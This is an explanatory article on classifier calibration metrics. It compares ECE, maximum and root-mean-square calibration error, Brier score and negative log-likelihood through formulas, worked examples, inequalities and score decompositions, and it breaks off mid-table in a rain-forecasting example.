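# Comparing calibration metrics for classifiers: ECE, maximum calibration error, root mean square calibration error, Brier score and negative log-likelihood

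## Predicted probabilities and the five metrics

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. A probabilistic classifier also gives each class a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. Its confidence is the probability it gives to the class it picks. People use these probabilities to make decisions. For example, a clinic might pass a scan to a doctor whenever the software's confidence falls below 0.9. That threshold only makes sense if predictions made with 0.9 confidence are right about nine times in ten.

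Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give the example of a diagnostic system that assigns 1,000 patients a cancer probability of 0.1. If the system is calibrated, about 100 of them have cancer. Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. If half the images in a set are dogs and half are cats, a model that outputs 0.5 for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its outputs can't be used to distinguish the dogs from the cats.

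Lane (2025) counts 82 major calibration metrics in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. Five of the most common are expected calibration error (ECE), maximum calibration error (MCE), root mean square calibration error (RMSCE), the Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL). The first three summarise the distance between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The Brier score and NLL compare each prediction with the actual outcome, so they also depend on how well the classifier tells the classes apart. Which of two models scores better can therefore depend on the metric.

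### The true rate, bins and the reliability diagram

The true rate at a given confidence is the proportion of correct predictions among all cases that receive that confidence. Write $C$ for the confidence, and let $A$ equal 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. The true rate is then

$$r(c) = P(A = 1 \mid C = c),$$

and the calibration gap at $c$ is $|r(c) - c|$. A perfectly calibrated classifier has a gap of zero at every confidence it produces.

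$r(c)$ is defined over the whole population of possible inputs, but a test set is finite. A neural network's confidence can take any value on a continuous scale, so a value like 0.8312 may appear only once in the test set. That one prediction is either right or wrong, so the observed rate is 1 or 0, which provides almost no information about $r(0.8312)$.

The usual workaround is to group predictions of similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, divided the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width. Some of these bins can be nearly empty, because many models give most of their predictions a probability close to 0 or 1. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, had this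 problem with word-tagging models and switched to bins with equal numbers of predictions. Their procedure sorts the predictions by probability, cuts the sorted list into runs of $\beta$ predictions, and merges a short last run into the one before it. The resulting bins are wider where predictions are sparser.

Putting an equal number of predictions, $\beta$, in each bin also limits the noise. The standard error of a bin's observed rate $p$ is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/\beta}$, which never exceeds $0.5/\sqrt{\beta}$. This maximum is 0.05 with 100 predictions per bin and 0.007 with the 5,000 that Nguyen and O'Connor used. They still called the choice of bin size "a major unsolved issue" because large bins average out real gaps, while small bins make random noise look like miscalibration.

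A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence (the model is right less often than its probabilities imply), and points above it indicate underconfidence. Lane recommends placing each marker at the bin's mean confidence, since a marker at the midpoint is misleading when the predictions are unevenly spread within the bin. Guo and colleagues point out that the standard diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between a point and the diagonal may concern half the test set or a handful of cases. Equal-count bins help a little, because the points are closer together where the predictions are more concentrated.

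### Formulas for the five metrics

Three of the metrics are summaries of the calibration gap. As population quantities they are

$$\text{ECE} = E\,|r(C) - C|, \qquad \text{RMSCE} = \sqrt{E\,(r(C) - C)^2}, \qquad \text{MCE} = \max_c |r(c) - c|,$$

where $E$ is the average over all inputs and the maximum runs over the confidences the classifier produces. ECE is the average gap. RMSCE squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end, and MCE keeps only the largest gap.

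Nobody can compute these directly from a test set, so published figures are nearly always binned estimates. Suppose $n$ predictions fall into bins, bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of them, their mean confidence is $\bar{c}_b$ and their observed rate of correct answers is $\bar{y}_b$. The estimates are

$$\widehat{\text{ECE}} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b|, \qquad \widehat{\text{RMSCE}} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,(\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b)^2}, \qquad \widehat{\text{MCE}} = \max_b |\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b|.$$

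Papers tend to use the same name for the population quantity and its estimate, although only the estimate depends on the bins.

The other two metrics need no bins. For predictions that are simply right or wrong, with confidence $c_i$ and outcome $a_i$ for prediction $i$, they are

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - a_i)^2, \qquad \text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[a_i \ln c_i + (1 - a_i)\ln(1 - c_i)\big].$$

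A correct prediction at 0.7 adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the Brier sum and $-\ln 0.7 = 0.357$ to the NLL sum. An incorrect one adds 0.49 and 1.204. The sample averages of these scores also estimate population quantities, $E(C - A)^2$ and its logarithmic counterpart, but each term can be computed directly from the data without first estimating a true rate. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

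Lower is better for all five metrics, and the best possible value is zero. Any perfectly calibrated classifier has a population ECE, RMSCE and MCE of zero, including the one that outputs 0.5 for every dog and cat. The Brier score and NLL are zero only if the classifier always assigns probability 1 to the correct class.

The Brier score and negative log-likelihood (the logarithmic score) are older than the three calibration errors. Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau proposed his score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952.

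ECE and MCE came much later. Guo and colleagues credit both to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues, but the same group had described them in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014). RMSCE is often associated with *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which estimated it with bins of about 100 predictions each. But Nguyen and O'Connor had defined an "RMS calibration error" in 2015, also with equal-count bins, and they took it from a 1983 decomposition of the Brier score.

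### One example through all five

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The model is slightly overconfident at 0.95, slightly underconfident at 0.70 and badly overconfident at 0.55. With one bin per level, the first three metrics follow from the last column:

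$$\text{ECE} = 0.5(0.05) + 0.4(0.05) + 0.1(0.25) = 0.07$$

$$\text{RMSCE} = \sqrt{0.5(0.05)^2 + 0.4(0.05)^2 + 0.1(0.25)^2} = \sqrt{0.0085} \approx 0.092$$

$$\text{MCE} = 0.25$$

The ten predictions at 0.55 contribute 36% of the ECE and 74% of the sum under the square root in RMSCE, and they alone determine the MCE.

For the Brier score, each prediction contributes its own squared error:

| Confidence | Squared error if right | Squared error if wrong | Total for the group |
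|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 45 × 0.0025 | 5 × 0.9025 | 4.625 |
| 0.70 | 30 × 0.09 | 10 × 0.49 | 7.600 |
| 0.55 | 3 × 0.2025 | 7 × 0.3025 | 2.725 |

The total is 14.95, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.1495. The same steps with logarithms give group totals of 17.29, 22.74 and 7.38, for a sum of 47.41, so the NLL is 0.474. In both scores the largest total comes from the 40 predictions at 0.70, where the calibration gap is small. Ten of those 40 were wrong, and a wrong answer at 0.70 adds a large penalty to both scores whether or not the 0.70 was well calibrated.

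| Metric | Possible range | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 to 1 | 0.07 |
| RMSCE | 0 to 1 | 0.092 |
| MCE | 0 to 1 | 0.25 |
| Brier score (right or wrong) | 0 to 1 | 0.1495 |
| NLL | 0 to infinity | 0.474 |

NLL has no upper limit because a single outcome to which the model gave probability zero makes the whole average infinite.

If the same predictions are split into two equal-count bins of 50, the 0.95 group fills one bin and everything else goes in the other. The mixed bin has a mean confidence of 0.67 and an observed rate of 0.66, so its gap is only 0.01, because the underconfidence at 0.70 nearly cancels the overconfidence at 0.55. The ECE drops from 0.07 to 0.03, the RMSCE from 0.092 to 0.036 and the MCE from 0.25 to 0.05. The Brier score and NLL do not change. Kumar and colleagues prove that this kind of averaging can lower the population error but never raise it, which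 is one reason binned estimates are biased.

The example's MCE of 0.25 is also subject to sampling noise, because it comes entirely from the ten predictions in the smallest group. By the formula above, that group's observed rate of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.145. Even a classifier that is right 55% of the time when it predicts 0.55 would get three or fewer out of ten right about 10% of the time.

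### Calibration with more than two classes

The example covered only whether each answer was right. A classifier with many classes produces a vector of probabilities, and calibration has three common meanings for such a vector.

Top-label calibration concerns only the probability of the predicted class. Among all predictions made with confidence 0.8, whatever the class, 80% should be correct. This is the most common form of calibration, and sometimes the only one that can be measured, because some classifiers report only the predicted class and its probability.

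Class-wise calibration, also called marginal calibration, applies the same test to every class separately. Among all patients to whom the model gives a 0.1 probability of aggressive cancer, a tenth should have it, even if aggressive cancer was never the model's top prediction. Kumar and colleagues argue for this version with the example of a patient who has a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The doctor needs the 10% to be accurate as much as the 50%.

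A model can have perfect top-label calibration and still be miscalibrated class by class. Suppose a model predicts class A half the time and class B the other half, always with confidence 0.6. If it is right in 70% of the A cases and 50% of the B cases, it is right 60% of the time overall, so its top-label calibration is perfect. But its confidence is too low when it predicts A and too high when it predicts B.

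Full-vector calibration (called joint, canonical or strong calibration in some papers) is the strictest. For example, among all inputs that receive exactly the vector (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), half should belong to the first class, a tenth to the second and two fifths to the third. This is close to unmeasurable when there are many classes because, as Lane notes, binning whole vectors would take a very large number of bins, most of them empty or nearly so.

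The five metrics don't all use the same part of the vector. ECE, RMSCE and MCE usually cover the top label only. The multiclass Brier score adds up the squared errors over all classes:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2,$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that prediction $i$ gives to class $k$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Multiclass NLL is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the true class. How the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes makes no difference to it.

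The same wrong answer can get quite different scores, depending on whether the metric uses only the top answer's confidence and correctness or the full probability vector. Suppose a three-class model puts 0.95 on the wrong class and 0.025 on each of the others. The first method gives a squared error of 0.9025 and a log loss of 3.00, while the second gives 1.854 and 3.69. Both versions appear in the literature under the same names. *AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) describes a Brier score of the first kind, which is also the kind in the worked example.

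In two-class problems, medical studies often bin the predicted probability of the disease, which may be well below 0.5, instead of the probability of the class the model picked. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* does this for a model that screens tissue images, and reports ECE and MCE over 15 equal-count bins along with the Brier score.

### Names and scales that clash

MCE is the most confusing of the abbreviations. Guo and colleagues use it for maximum calibration error, while Kumar and colleagues use it for marginal calibration error, a root-mean-square average of class-by-class gaps that does not measure the worst case. Lane's review uses both meanings in consecutive subsections.

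ECE goes by several names. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich call it "MAD calibration error", and other authors take the first letter to stand for "empirical" or "estimated". With equal-count bins, it is sometimes called adaptive calibration error or equal-mass ECE. Kumar and colleagues call RMSCE simply "calibration error" and use "ECE" for the average absolute gap.

The Brier score has at least two scales. Brier's original version sums over all classes and runs from 0 to 2, and on that scale the worked example would score 0.299 instead of 0.1495. Lane divides the sum by the number of classes. This gives a range from 0 to 1 with two classes, but with ten classes the worst possible score is 0.2, so a value of 0.15 could be good on one scale and very poor on another.

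Definitions of NLL also vary. Guo and colleagues write it as a sum over the test set, which would make the example's value 47.4. Lane's multiclass formula again divides by the number of classes, which is unusual. Papers also often report calibration errors as percentages, so an RMSCE of 22.3 in the 2018 paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich is 0.223 on the scale used here.

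## Mathematical results on average, root-mean-square and worst-case gaps

ECE, RMSCE and MCE all start from the calibration gap in each bin and the share of predictions in that bin. They differ only in how they combine the gaps into one number. This makes it possible to prove how far apart the three values can be, and to construct two models whose ranking depends on the metric.

### Three norms of one list

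Write $g_b$ for the gap in bin $b$ and $w_b = n_b/n$ for the bin's share of the predictions. For any $p \geq 1$, the quantity

$$\text{CE}_p = \Big(\sum_b w_b\, g_b^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

is a weighted $p$-norm, a standard measure of the overall size of a list of numbers. Setting $p = 1$ gives ECE and $p = 2$ gives RMSCE. As $p$ grows, the largest gap makes up more and more of the sum, and in the limit $\text{CE}_p$ equals MCE. Lane notes that researchers rarely use any other value of $p$.

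The limit also explains why MCE doesn't depend on bin size. Suppose the worst bin has share $w$ and gap $g$. It contributes $w g^p$ to the sum, so $\text{CE}_p$ is at least $w^{1/p} g$ and at most $g$. As $p$ grows, $w^{1/p}$ approaches 1 however small $w$ is, so $\text{CE}_p$ approaches $g$. In the earlier example, the worst bin had $w = 0.1$ and $g = 0.25$, so the lower bound is 0.025 at $p = 1$, 0.079 at $p = 2$, 0.199 at $p = 10$ and 0.244 at $p = 100$.

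### How far apart the three can be

Four inequalities hold whenever the three metrics use the same bins and the same weights.

**ECE ≤ RMSCE.** The variance of a list of numbers is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. For the list of gaps, this means

$$\text{RMSCE}^2 = \text{ECE}^2 + \text{Var}(g).$$

A variance is never negative, so RMSCE is at least as large as ECE. Because of the variance term, RMSCE also reflects the spread of the gaps around their average. In the earlier example, RMSCE² was 0.0085 and ECE² was 0.0049. The difference of 0.0036 is the variance of the gaps, so their standard deviation is 0.06.

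**RMSCE ≤ MCE.** No squared gap exceeds MCE², so their weighted average doesn't either.

**RMSCE² ≤ ECE × MCE.** Each squared gap $g_b^2$ is at most $g_b \times \text{MCE}$, because no gap exceeds the MCE. Averaging both sides over the bins gives the result.

**MCE is at most ECE / $w$**, where $w$ is the share of predictions in the worst bin. This holds because ECE is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is $w \times \text{MCE}$.

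ECE can exceed MCE when the two are computed with different bins. In the earlier example, ECE was 0.07 with three bins and MCE was 0.05 with two.

The ordering also assumes one probability per prediction, such as top-label confidence. For metrics that combine the errors of all $n$ classes, *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) proves a weaker result, which for these two metrics is ECE ≤ √n × RMSCE. For example, if a model always gives one class 0.1 too much probability and another 0.1 too little, the absolute errors add up to 0.2 but the root of the summed squares is only 0.141, so ECE is larger than RMSCE.

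A low MCE therefore guarantees a low ECE and RMSCE. If MCE is 0.03, neither can exceed 0.03. This bound still holds if the share of predictions in each bin changes, as long as the gap in each bin stays the same. MCE is the largest ECE that any such change could produce, because ECE equals MCE when every prediction falls in the bin with the largest gap.

The upper limit that ECE places on MCE depends on $w$ and is often useless. With 15 equal-count bins, $w$ is 1/15, so an ECE of 0.02 limits MCE to 0.30. With equal-width bins, the worst bin may hold only 1% of the predictions, and the same ECE then gives a limit of 2, which is uninformative because a gap can't exceed 1. An ECE of 0.02 is compatible with any gap in a bin that holds 2% of the predictions or fewer.

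### Two models in opposite order

Suppose model A's predicted probabilities are all off by 0.04, while model B's are off by 0.40 on 5% of its predictions and exact on the rest.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.04 | 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 | B |
| RMSCE | 0.04 | √(0.05 × 0.40²) ≈ 0.089 | A |
| MCE | 0.04 | 0.40 | A |

For each model, some of the inequalities hold with equality. Model A's gaps are all equal, so its ECE, RMSCE and MCE are the same. Model B's gaps are either zero or the maximum, so its RMSCE² equals ECE × MCE and its MCE equals ECE divided by 0.05.

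If all the gaps are overconfidence, A's ECE means that in 1,000 predictions it makes 40 more errors than its probabilities imply, spread across all of them. B makes 20 more, all within a group of 50. If B gave each of those 50 predictions a confidence of 0.90, about 45 should have been right, but only 25 were.

If the bad group has a gap of 0.40, B has a lower ECE than A when the group makes up less than 10% of predictions, and a lower RMSCE when it makes up less than 1%. A has the lower MCE however small the group is.

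Published results show the same kind of disagreement. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues tested image classifiers on data that included examples from outside the classes the networks had learned. They had already recalibrated the networks with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data. The table gives their results for four datasets, converted from percentages. The last column gives a lower bound on MCE, RMSCE² / ECE, which isn't in their paper but follows from RMSCE² ≤ ECE × MCE.

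| Training dataset | RMSCE | ECE | Smallest possible MCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.223 | 0.109 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.194 | 0.126 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.147 | 0.113 | 0.19 |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.16 |

The house-number classifier had the worst RMSCE of the four but the third-worst ECE. Its average gap was 0.109, yet at least one bin of about 100 predictions must have had a gap of 0.46 or more. The two metrics also disagreed after the researchers fine-tuned the networks on unrelated images to make them less confident on unfamiliar inputs. CIFAR-10 then had a higher RMSCE than CIFAR-100 (0.093 against 0.082) but a lower ECE (0.056 against 0.065). These figures compare datasets, but the two metrics can rank rival models on one dataset differently for the same mathematical reason.

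### What each metric assumes about harm

ECE suits cases where harm is proportional to the gap. Suppose an action gains £100 if a prediction is right and loses £50 if it is wrong, a difference of £150. Someone who trusts a probability that is off by 0.04 misjudges the action's expected value by 0.04 × £150 = £6, and a gap of 0.40 raises the error to £60. Averaged over all predictions, the error is £6 for model A and £3 for model B, so B is better, as its lower ECE indicates. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) defends the absolute gap because it limits the error in the expected payoff for any decision with bounded payoffs.

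But misjudging an action's value costs nothing if the person would have made the same choice anyway. Allowing for this can lead to a squared penalty. Suppose many people use the same predictions, each acts only if the probability is above a personal threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gap changes the decision only for people whose threshold lies between the stated probability and the true rate. The share of such people equals the gap. If the loss from a wrong decision is the distance between the true rate and the threshold, these people lose half the gap on average. The expected loss per prediction is therefore half the squared gap, or 0.0008 for A and 0.004 for B. Under this assumption B does five times as much harm, and RMSCE ranks the models correctly. (RMSCE² is also one component of the Brier score.)

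MCE is suitable when the largest gap alone determines the harm. For example, a contract might require that no stated probability be off by more than 0.10. Model A would meet that requirement, but B would fail it even if its bad group shrank from 5% of predictions to 0.05%.

All three metrics use absolute differences in probability, which can hide large relative errors. Lane gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.001 to events that happen 1% of the time. The model underestimates the risk by a factor of ten, but the gap is only 0.009, so even MCE would barely reflect it. If the event is a rare disaster, this could be the model's most important error.

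### The direction of the error

ECE, RMSCE and MCE don't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because taking absolute values or squares removes the sign of the gap. A model that is overconfident by 0.04 everywhere has the same value on all three metrics as one underconfident by 0.04 everywhere.

Overconfidence and underconfidence have different consequences. In the clinic that passes a scan to a doctor whenever the software's confidence is below 0.9, underconfident software wastes the doctor's time, while overconfident software lets mistakes through unchecked. Neural networks are not always overconfident. Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) found in *Socrates Loss* that changing only the loss function, the quantity a network minimises during training, could produce models that were underconfident, or overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at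 others.

Subtracting a model's overall accuracy from its average confidence shows whether it is overconfident or underconfident overall. The earlier example had an average confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.78, so it was overconfident by 0.03. The size of this difference never exceeds ECE, and equals it only when all the gaps have the same sign. In the example, ECE was larger, at 0.07, because underconfidence at 0.70 cancelled some of the overconfidence elsewhere when calculating the overall difference. A reliability diagram shows whether each bin is overconfident or underconfident.

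### The argument over the worst case

In 2017, Guo and colleagues made the usual case for MCE, which is that one may want to minimise the worst deviation between confidence and accuracy in high-risk applications that depend on reliable confidence. They still used ECE as their main metric.

Even when the stakes are high, an average can be enough if people know how much harm an error at each confidence level would do. They can multiply each gap by that harm and take the average. A maximum is more useful when they don't know which predictions will matter, or when the mix of predictions may change after deployment. If model B's bad group grew from 5% to 50% of cases, its ECE would rise from 0.02 to 0.20, while A's would stay at 0.04. B's MCE of 0.40 would have shown this risk in advance.

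Another reason is that a limit on ECE applies only to the weighted sum of the gaps, while a limit on MCE applies to each gap separately, as *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) sets out. A patient in model B's poorly calibrated group doesn't benefit from the model's accuracy on everyone else.

MCE also matters when someone can choose which predictions to exploit. If a forecaster offers bets at its stated probabilities with a fixed safety margin, an opponent who knows where the forecasts are wrong will bet only there, so a margin based on the average gap is too small. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) proves that a single error margin is sound against every strategy that depends only on the forecast if and only if MCE is below that margin.

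Objections to MCE are mostly about how hard it is to measure. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error*, point out that the largest gap may be in a bin with so few predictions that a test set almost never reveals it. If a bin receives one prediction in 1,000, a test set needs about 100,000 predictions to put 100 in that bin, which is enough for a standard error of at most 0.05. With smaller test sets, sampling noise in sparse bins can determine the maximum. Lane's review adds that MCE is highly sensitive to where the bin edges are when gaps vary widely between bins, although Lane also considers it perhaps the most suitable metric for safety-critical uses.

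Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues report ECE with equal-width bins, ECE with equal-count bins and a class-by-class version. They omit MCE because sparsely filled bins and rare events can distort it, though they accept that the worst case often matters more than the average in high-stakes applications.

These objections apply to estimating MCE from a limited test set. The worst gap may still matter, and none of the substitutes that Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues report measures it. Most of the measurement problem goes away when every bin has enough predictions, so a published MCE is much easier to interpret if the paper also gives the number of predictions in the worst bin.

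Lane describes one compromise between the average and the maximum, called region-balanced ECE. It drops bins with fewer than a set number of predictions and takes an unweighted average of the remaining gaps. The three-bin example would score (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.117 if all its bins qualified, compared with an ECE of 0.07 and an MCE of 0.25. The drawback is that a minimum size removes the rare predictions that are the reason for using MCE.

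### Weighting the gaps before taking the maximum

A different solution is to multiply each gap by its frequency first. A course handout, the University of Washington's *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics*, defines MCE this way:

$$\text{MCE}_{\text{weighted}} = \max_b\, w_b\, g_b.$$

The draft textbook *Uncertain* uses the same definition and explains that the weights avoid having to measure gaps on very small groups. Bairaktari and Nguyen obtain it as the limiting case of their family of norms, which places the weight inside the power, as $(w_b g_b)^p$. With this weighting, a bin with 1% of the predictions can contribute at most 0.01. Anyone who needs the error to be below 0.01 can therefore skip all smaller bins, which leaves at most 100 to check.

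This definition reverses the order of ECE and MCE. ECE is the sum of the terms $w_b g_b$, and the weighted maximum is the largest of those terms, so with $m$ bins

$$\text{MCE}_{\text{weighted}} \leq \text{ECE} \leq m \times \text{MCE}_{\text{weighted}}.$$

In the three-bin example, the weighted gaps are 0.025, 0.020 and 0.025. The weighted MCE is 0.025, a tenth of the usual MCE and well below the ECE of 0.07. The slight overconfidence at 0.95, which affects half the predictions, now counts as much as the severe overconfidence at 0.55.

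The weighted MCE also depends on how many different probabilities a model produces. If model A spreads its predictions evenly over 10 values, its weighted MCE is 0.04 / 10 = 0.004. If it spreads them over 100 values, the weighted MCE is 0.0004, although every prediction is still off by 0.04. A low weighted MCE may therefore only reflect predictions spread over many values. Unlike a low unweighted MCE, it does not guarantee a low ECE, because the bound on ECE now includes the factor $m$.

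## Mathematical results on what the Brier score and NLL measure besides calibration

The Brier score and NLL are each the sum of a calibration term, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model, and a refinement term, which is lower when the model separates the outcomes better. In the earlier example of 100 predictions, refinement makes up about 94% of the Brier score and 95% of the NLL. A model with worse calibration than another can therefore still get a better Brier score or NLL if its refinement term is low enough.

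### Properness

A proper score is strictly proper if every report other than the true probability has a worse expected score. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), Winkler and Murphy gave this definition in 1968, and their examples included the Brier and logarithmic scores.

Suppose an event has true probability $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$. The Brier penalty is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't, so the expected score is

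$$\begin{aligned} q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 &= p^2 - 2pq + q \\ &= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q). \end{aligned}$$

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

Some reasonable-looking penalties, such as the absolute error, are not proper. The expected absolute error is $q(1-p) + (1-q)p$. For $q = 0.7$ this equals $0.7 - 0.4p$, which is lowest at $p = 1$, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by claiming certainty about an event that has a 70% chance of happening.

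The formula also shows that a wrong probability may raise the expected Brier score only slightly. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) gives an example in which the true risk is 0.1. Forecasting 0.1 gives an expected score of 0.09, and forecasting 0.2 raises it to 0.10. If the true risk is 0.2, forecasting it correctly gives an expected score of 0.16. This correct forecast scores worse than the incorrect one because an event with a 0.2 risk is harder to predict than one with a 0.1 risk.

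### Splitting the scores into two parts

Take all the predictions with confidence $c$. A proportion $r(c)$ of them are correct, so the formula above gives their expected Brier score if $p$ is replaced with $c$ and $q$ with $r(c)$. Averaging over all confidences gives

$$E(C-A)^2 = \underbrace{E\,(r(C)-C)^2}_{\text{RMSCE}^2} + \underbrace{E\,[r(C)(1-r(C))]}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

The refinement part is zero if every true rate is 0 or 1, and largest if every true rate is 0.5.

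NLL splits in the same way. For predictions with confidence $c$ and true rate $r$, the expected NLL is $-r\ln c - (1-r)\ln(1-c)$. Adding and subtracting the same expression with $r$ in place of $c$ gives

$$\underbrace{r\ln\frac{r}{c} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-c}}_{\text{Kullback–Leibler divergence}} \; + \; \underbrace{\big[-r\ln r - (1-r)\ln(1-r)\big]}_{\text{entropy}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the extra NLL from stating $c$ when the true rate is $r$. It is zero when $c = r$ and positive otherwise, so NLL is strictly proper too. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome remains when the forecaster knows $r$. The calibration part of NLL is the average KL divergence, and the refinement part is the average entropy.

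The table applies both splits to the 100-prediction example.

| Confidence | Observed rate | Share | Squared gap | $r(1-r)$ | KL divergence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.0900 | 0.0207 | 0.3251 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.0025 | 0.1875 | 0.0062 | 0.5623 |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.2100 | 0.1274 | 0.6109 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.0085 | 0.1410 | 0.0255 | 0.4486 |

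The Brier score is 0.0085 + 0.141 = 0.1495, and the NLL is 0.026 + 0.449 = 0.474, apart from rounding. The groups at 0.95 and 0.70 have equal squared gaps, but the KL divergence is more than three times as large for the group at 0.95, because the logarithmic penalty is steeper near 0 and 1.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a three-term split of the Brier score in 1973. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) uses this form, in which the score equals calibration minus resolution plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, where $\bar{y}$ is the overall rate, and resolution is the variance of the group rates around $\bar{y}$. In the example, $\bar{y}$ is 0.78, so the Brier score is 0.0085 − 0.0306 + 0.1716. Refinement is uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so on a fixed set of outcomes, refinement improves exactly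 when resolution increases.

DeGroot and Fienberg extended the split in 1983 to every proper score for events with two outcomes. Bröcker (2008; journal version 2009) proved it for any finite number of outcomes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*. The proof uses only properness. The expected score for stating $c$ when the true rate is $r$ equals the best achievable expected score at $r$ plus an excess, and properness means the excess can't be negative.

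With more than two classes, the calibration part of the split measures calibration of the whole probability vector. RMSCE usually covers only the top label, so subtracting its square from a multiclass Brier score doesn't give the refinement part.

The split is also exact only if all the predictions in a bin have the same confidence. With the two equal-count bins from the earlier example, the squared RMSCE is 0.0013 and the estimated refinement is 0.1572, which add up to 0.1585 instead of 0.1495. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) points out that very small bins cause the opposite problem. If every prediction has its own confidence and its own bin, every observed rate is 0 or 1, so the estimated refinement is zero and the whole score is counted as calibration error. Neither problem affects the total score, because it is computed without bins.

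### Perfect calibration without useful predictions

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. One model predicts a probability of 0.10, the base rate, for every patient. Another predicts 0.40 for 200 patients, 70 of whom have the disease, and 0.05 for the other 800, 30 of whom have it.

| | Always 0.10 | Two-level model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.02 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.075 |
| Calibration part of Brier | 0 | 0.0006 |
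| Refinement part of Brier | 0.090 | 0.0744 |
| NLL | 0.325 | 0.260 |

The base-rate model has an ECE of zero, but it gives every patient the same probability, so it can't help a clinic with time to examine only 200 patients decide which ones to examine. A random choice would find about 20 of the 100 cases, while examining the 200 patients to whom the two-level model gave 0.40 would find 70. The two-level model also has a lower Brier score and NLL than the base-rate model.

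The base-rate model's Brier score of 0.09 may look good because the scale runs to 1. For a disease with a base rate of 1%, always predicting 0.01 would look even better, with a score of 0.0099. Ferrer and Ramos therefore divide a model's score by the score of the base-rate prediction. This ratio is 0.83 for the two-level model's Brier score and 0.80 for its NLL. A ratio above 1 means always predicting the base rate would score better, which cannot happen if the model is perfectly calibrated.

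But a value close to 1 doesn't prove that a model is bad. Hoessly explains that if every patient's true risk is close to 10%, even predictions that match those risks exactly score about 0.09, because the patients' risks barely differ.

*RCProb* (2026) compares methods that turn large collections of decision trees into simpler, more interpretable models. The method with the lowest ECE, DFT, had much worse Brier scores and log loss. Its average confidence of 0.723 was close to its accuracy of 0.717, but mainly because its confidence was low. The paper's own method was more overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.910, but also much more accurate, at 0.861. The paper's statistical tests didn't establish that the methods differed in ECE, which is another reason not to choose between them on ECE alone.

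### A better score with worse calibration

Conversely, a low Brier score does not guarantee good calibration. Suppose two forecasters predict rain on the same 1,000 days, and it rains on half of them. The cautious forecaster gives a 0.60 probability of rain on 500 days, of which 300 are wet, and 0.40 on the other 500, of which 200 are wet. The bold forecaster gives 0.99 on 500 days, of which 450 are wet, and 0.01 on the other 500, of which 50 are wet.

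| | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.09 |
| Calibration part of Brier | 0 | 0.0081 |
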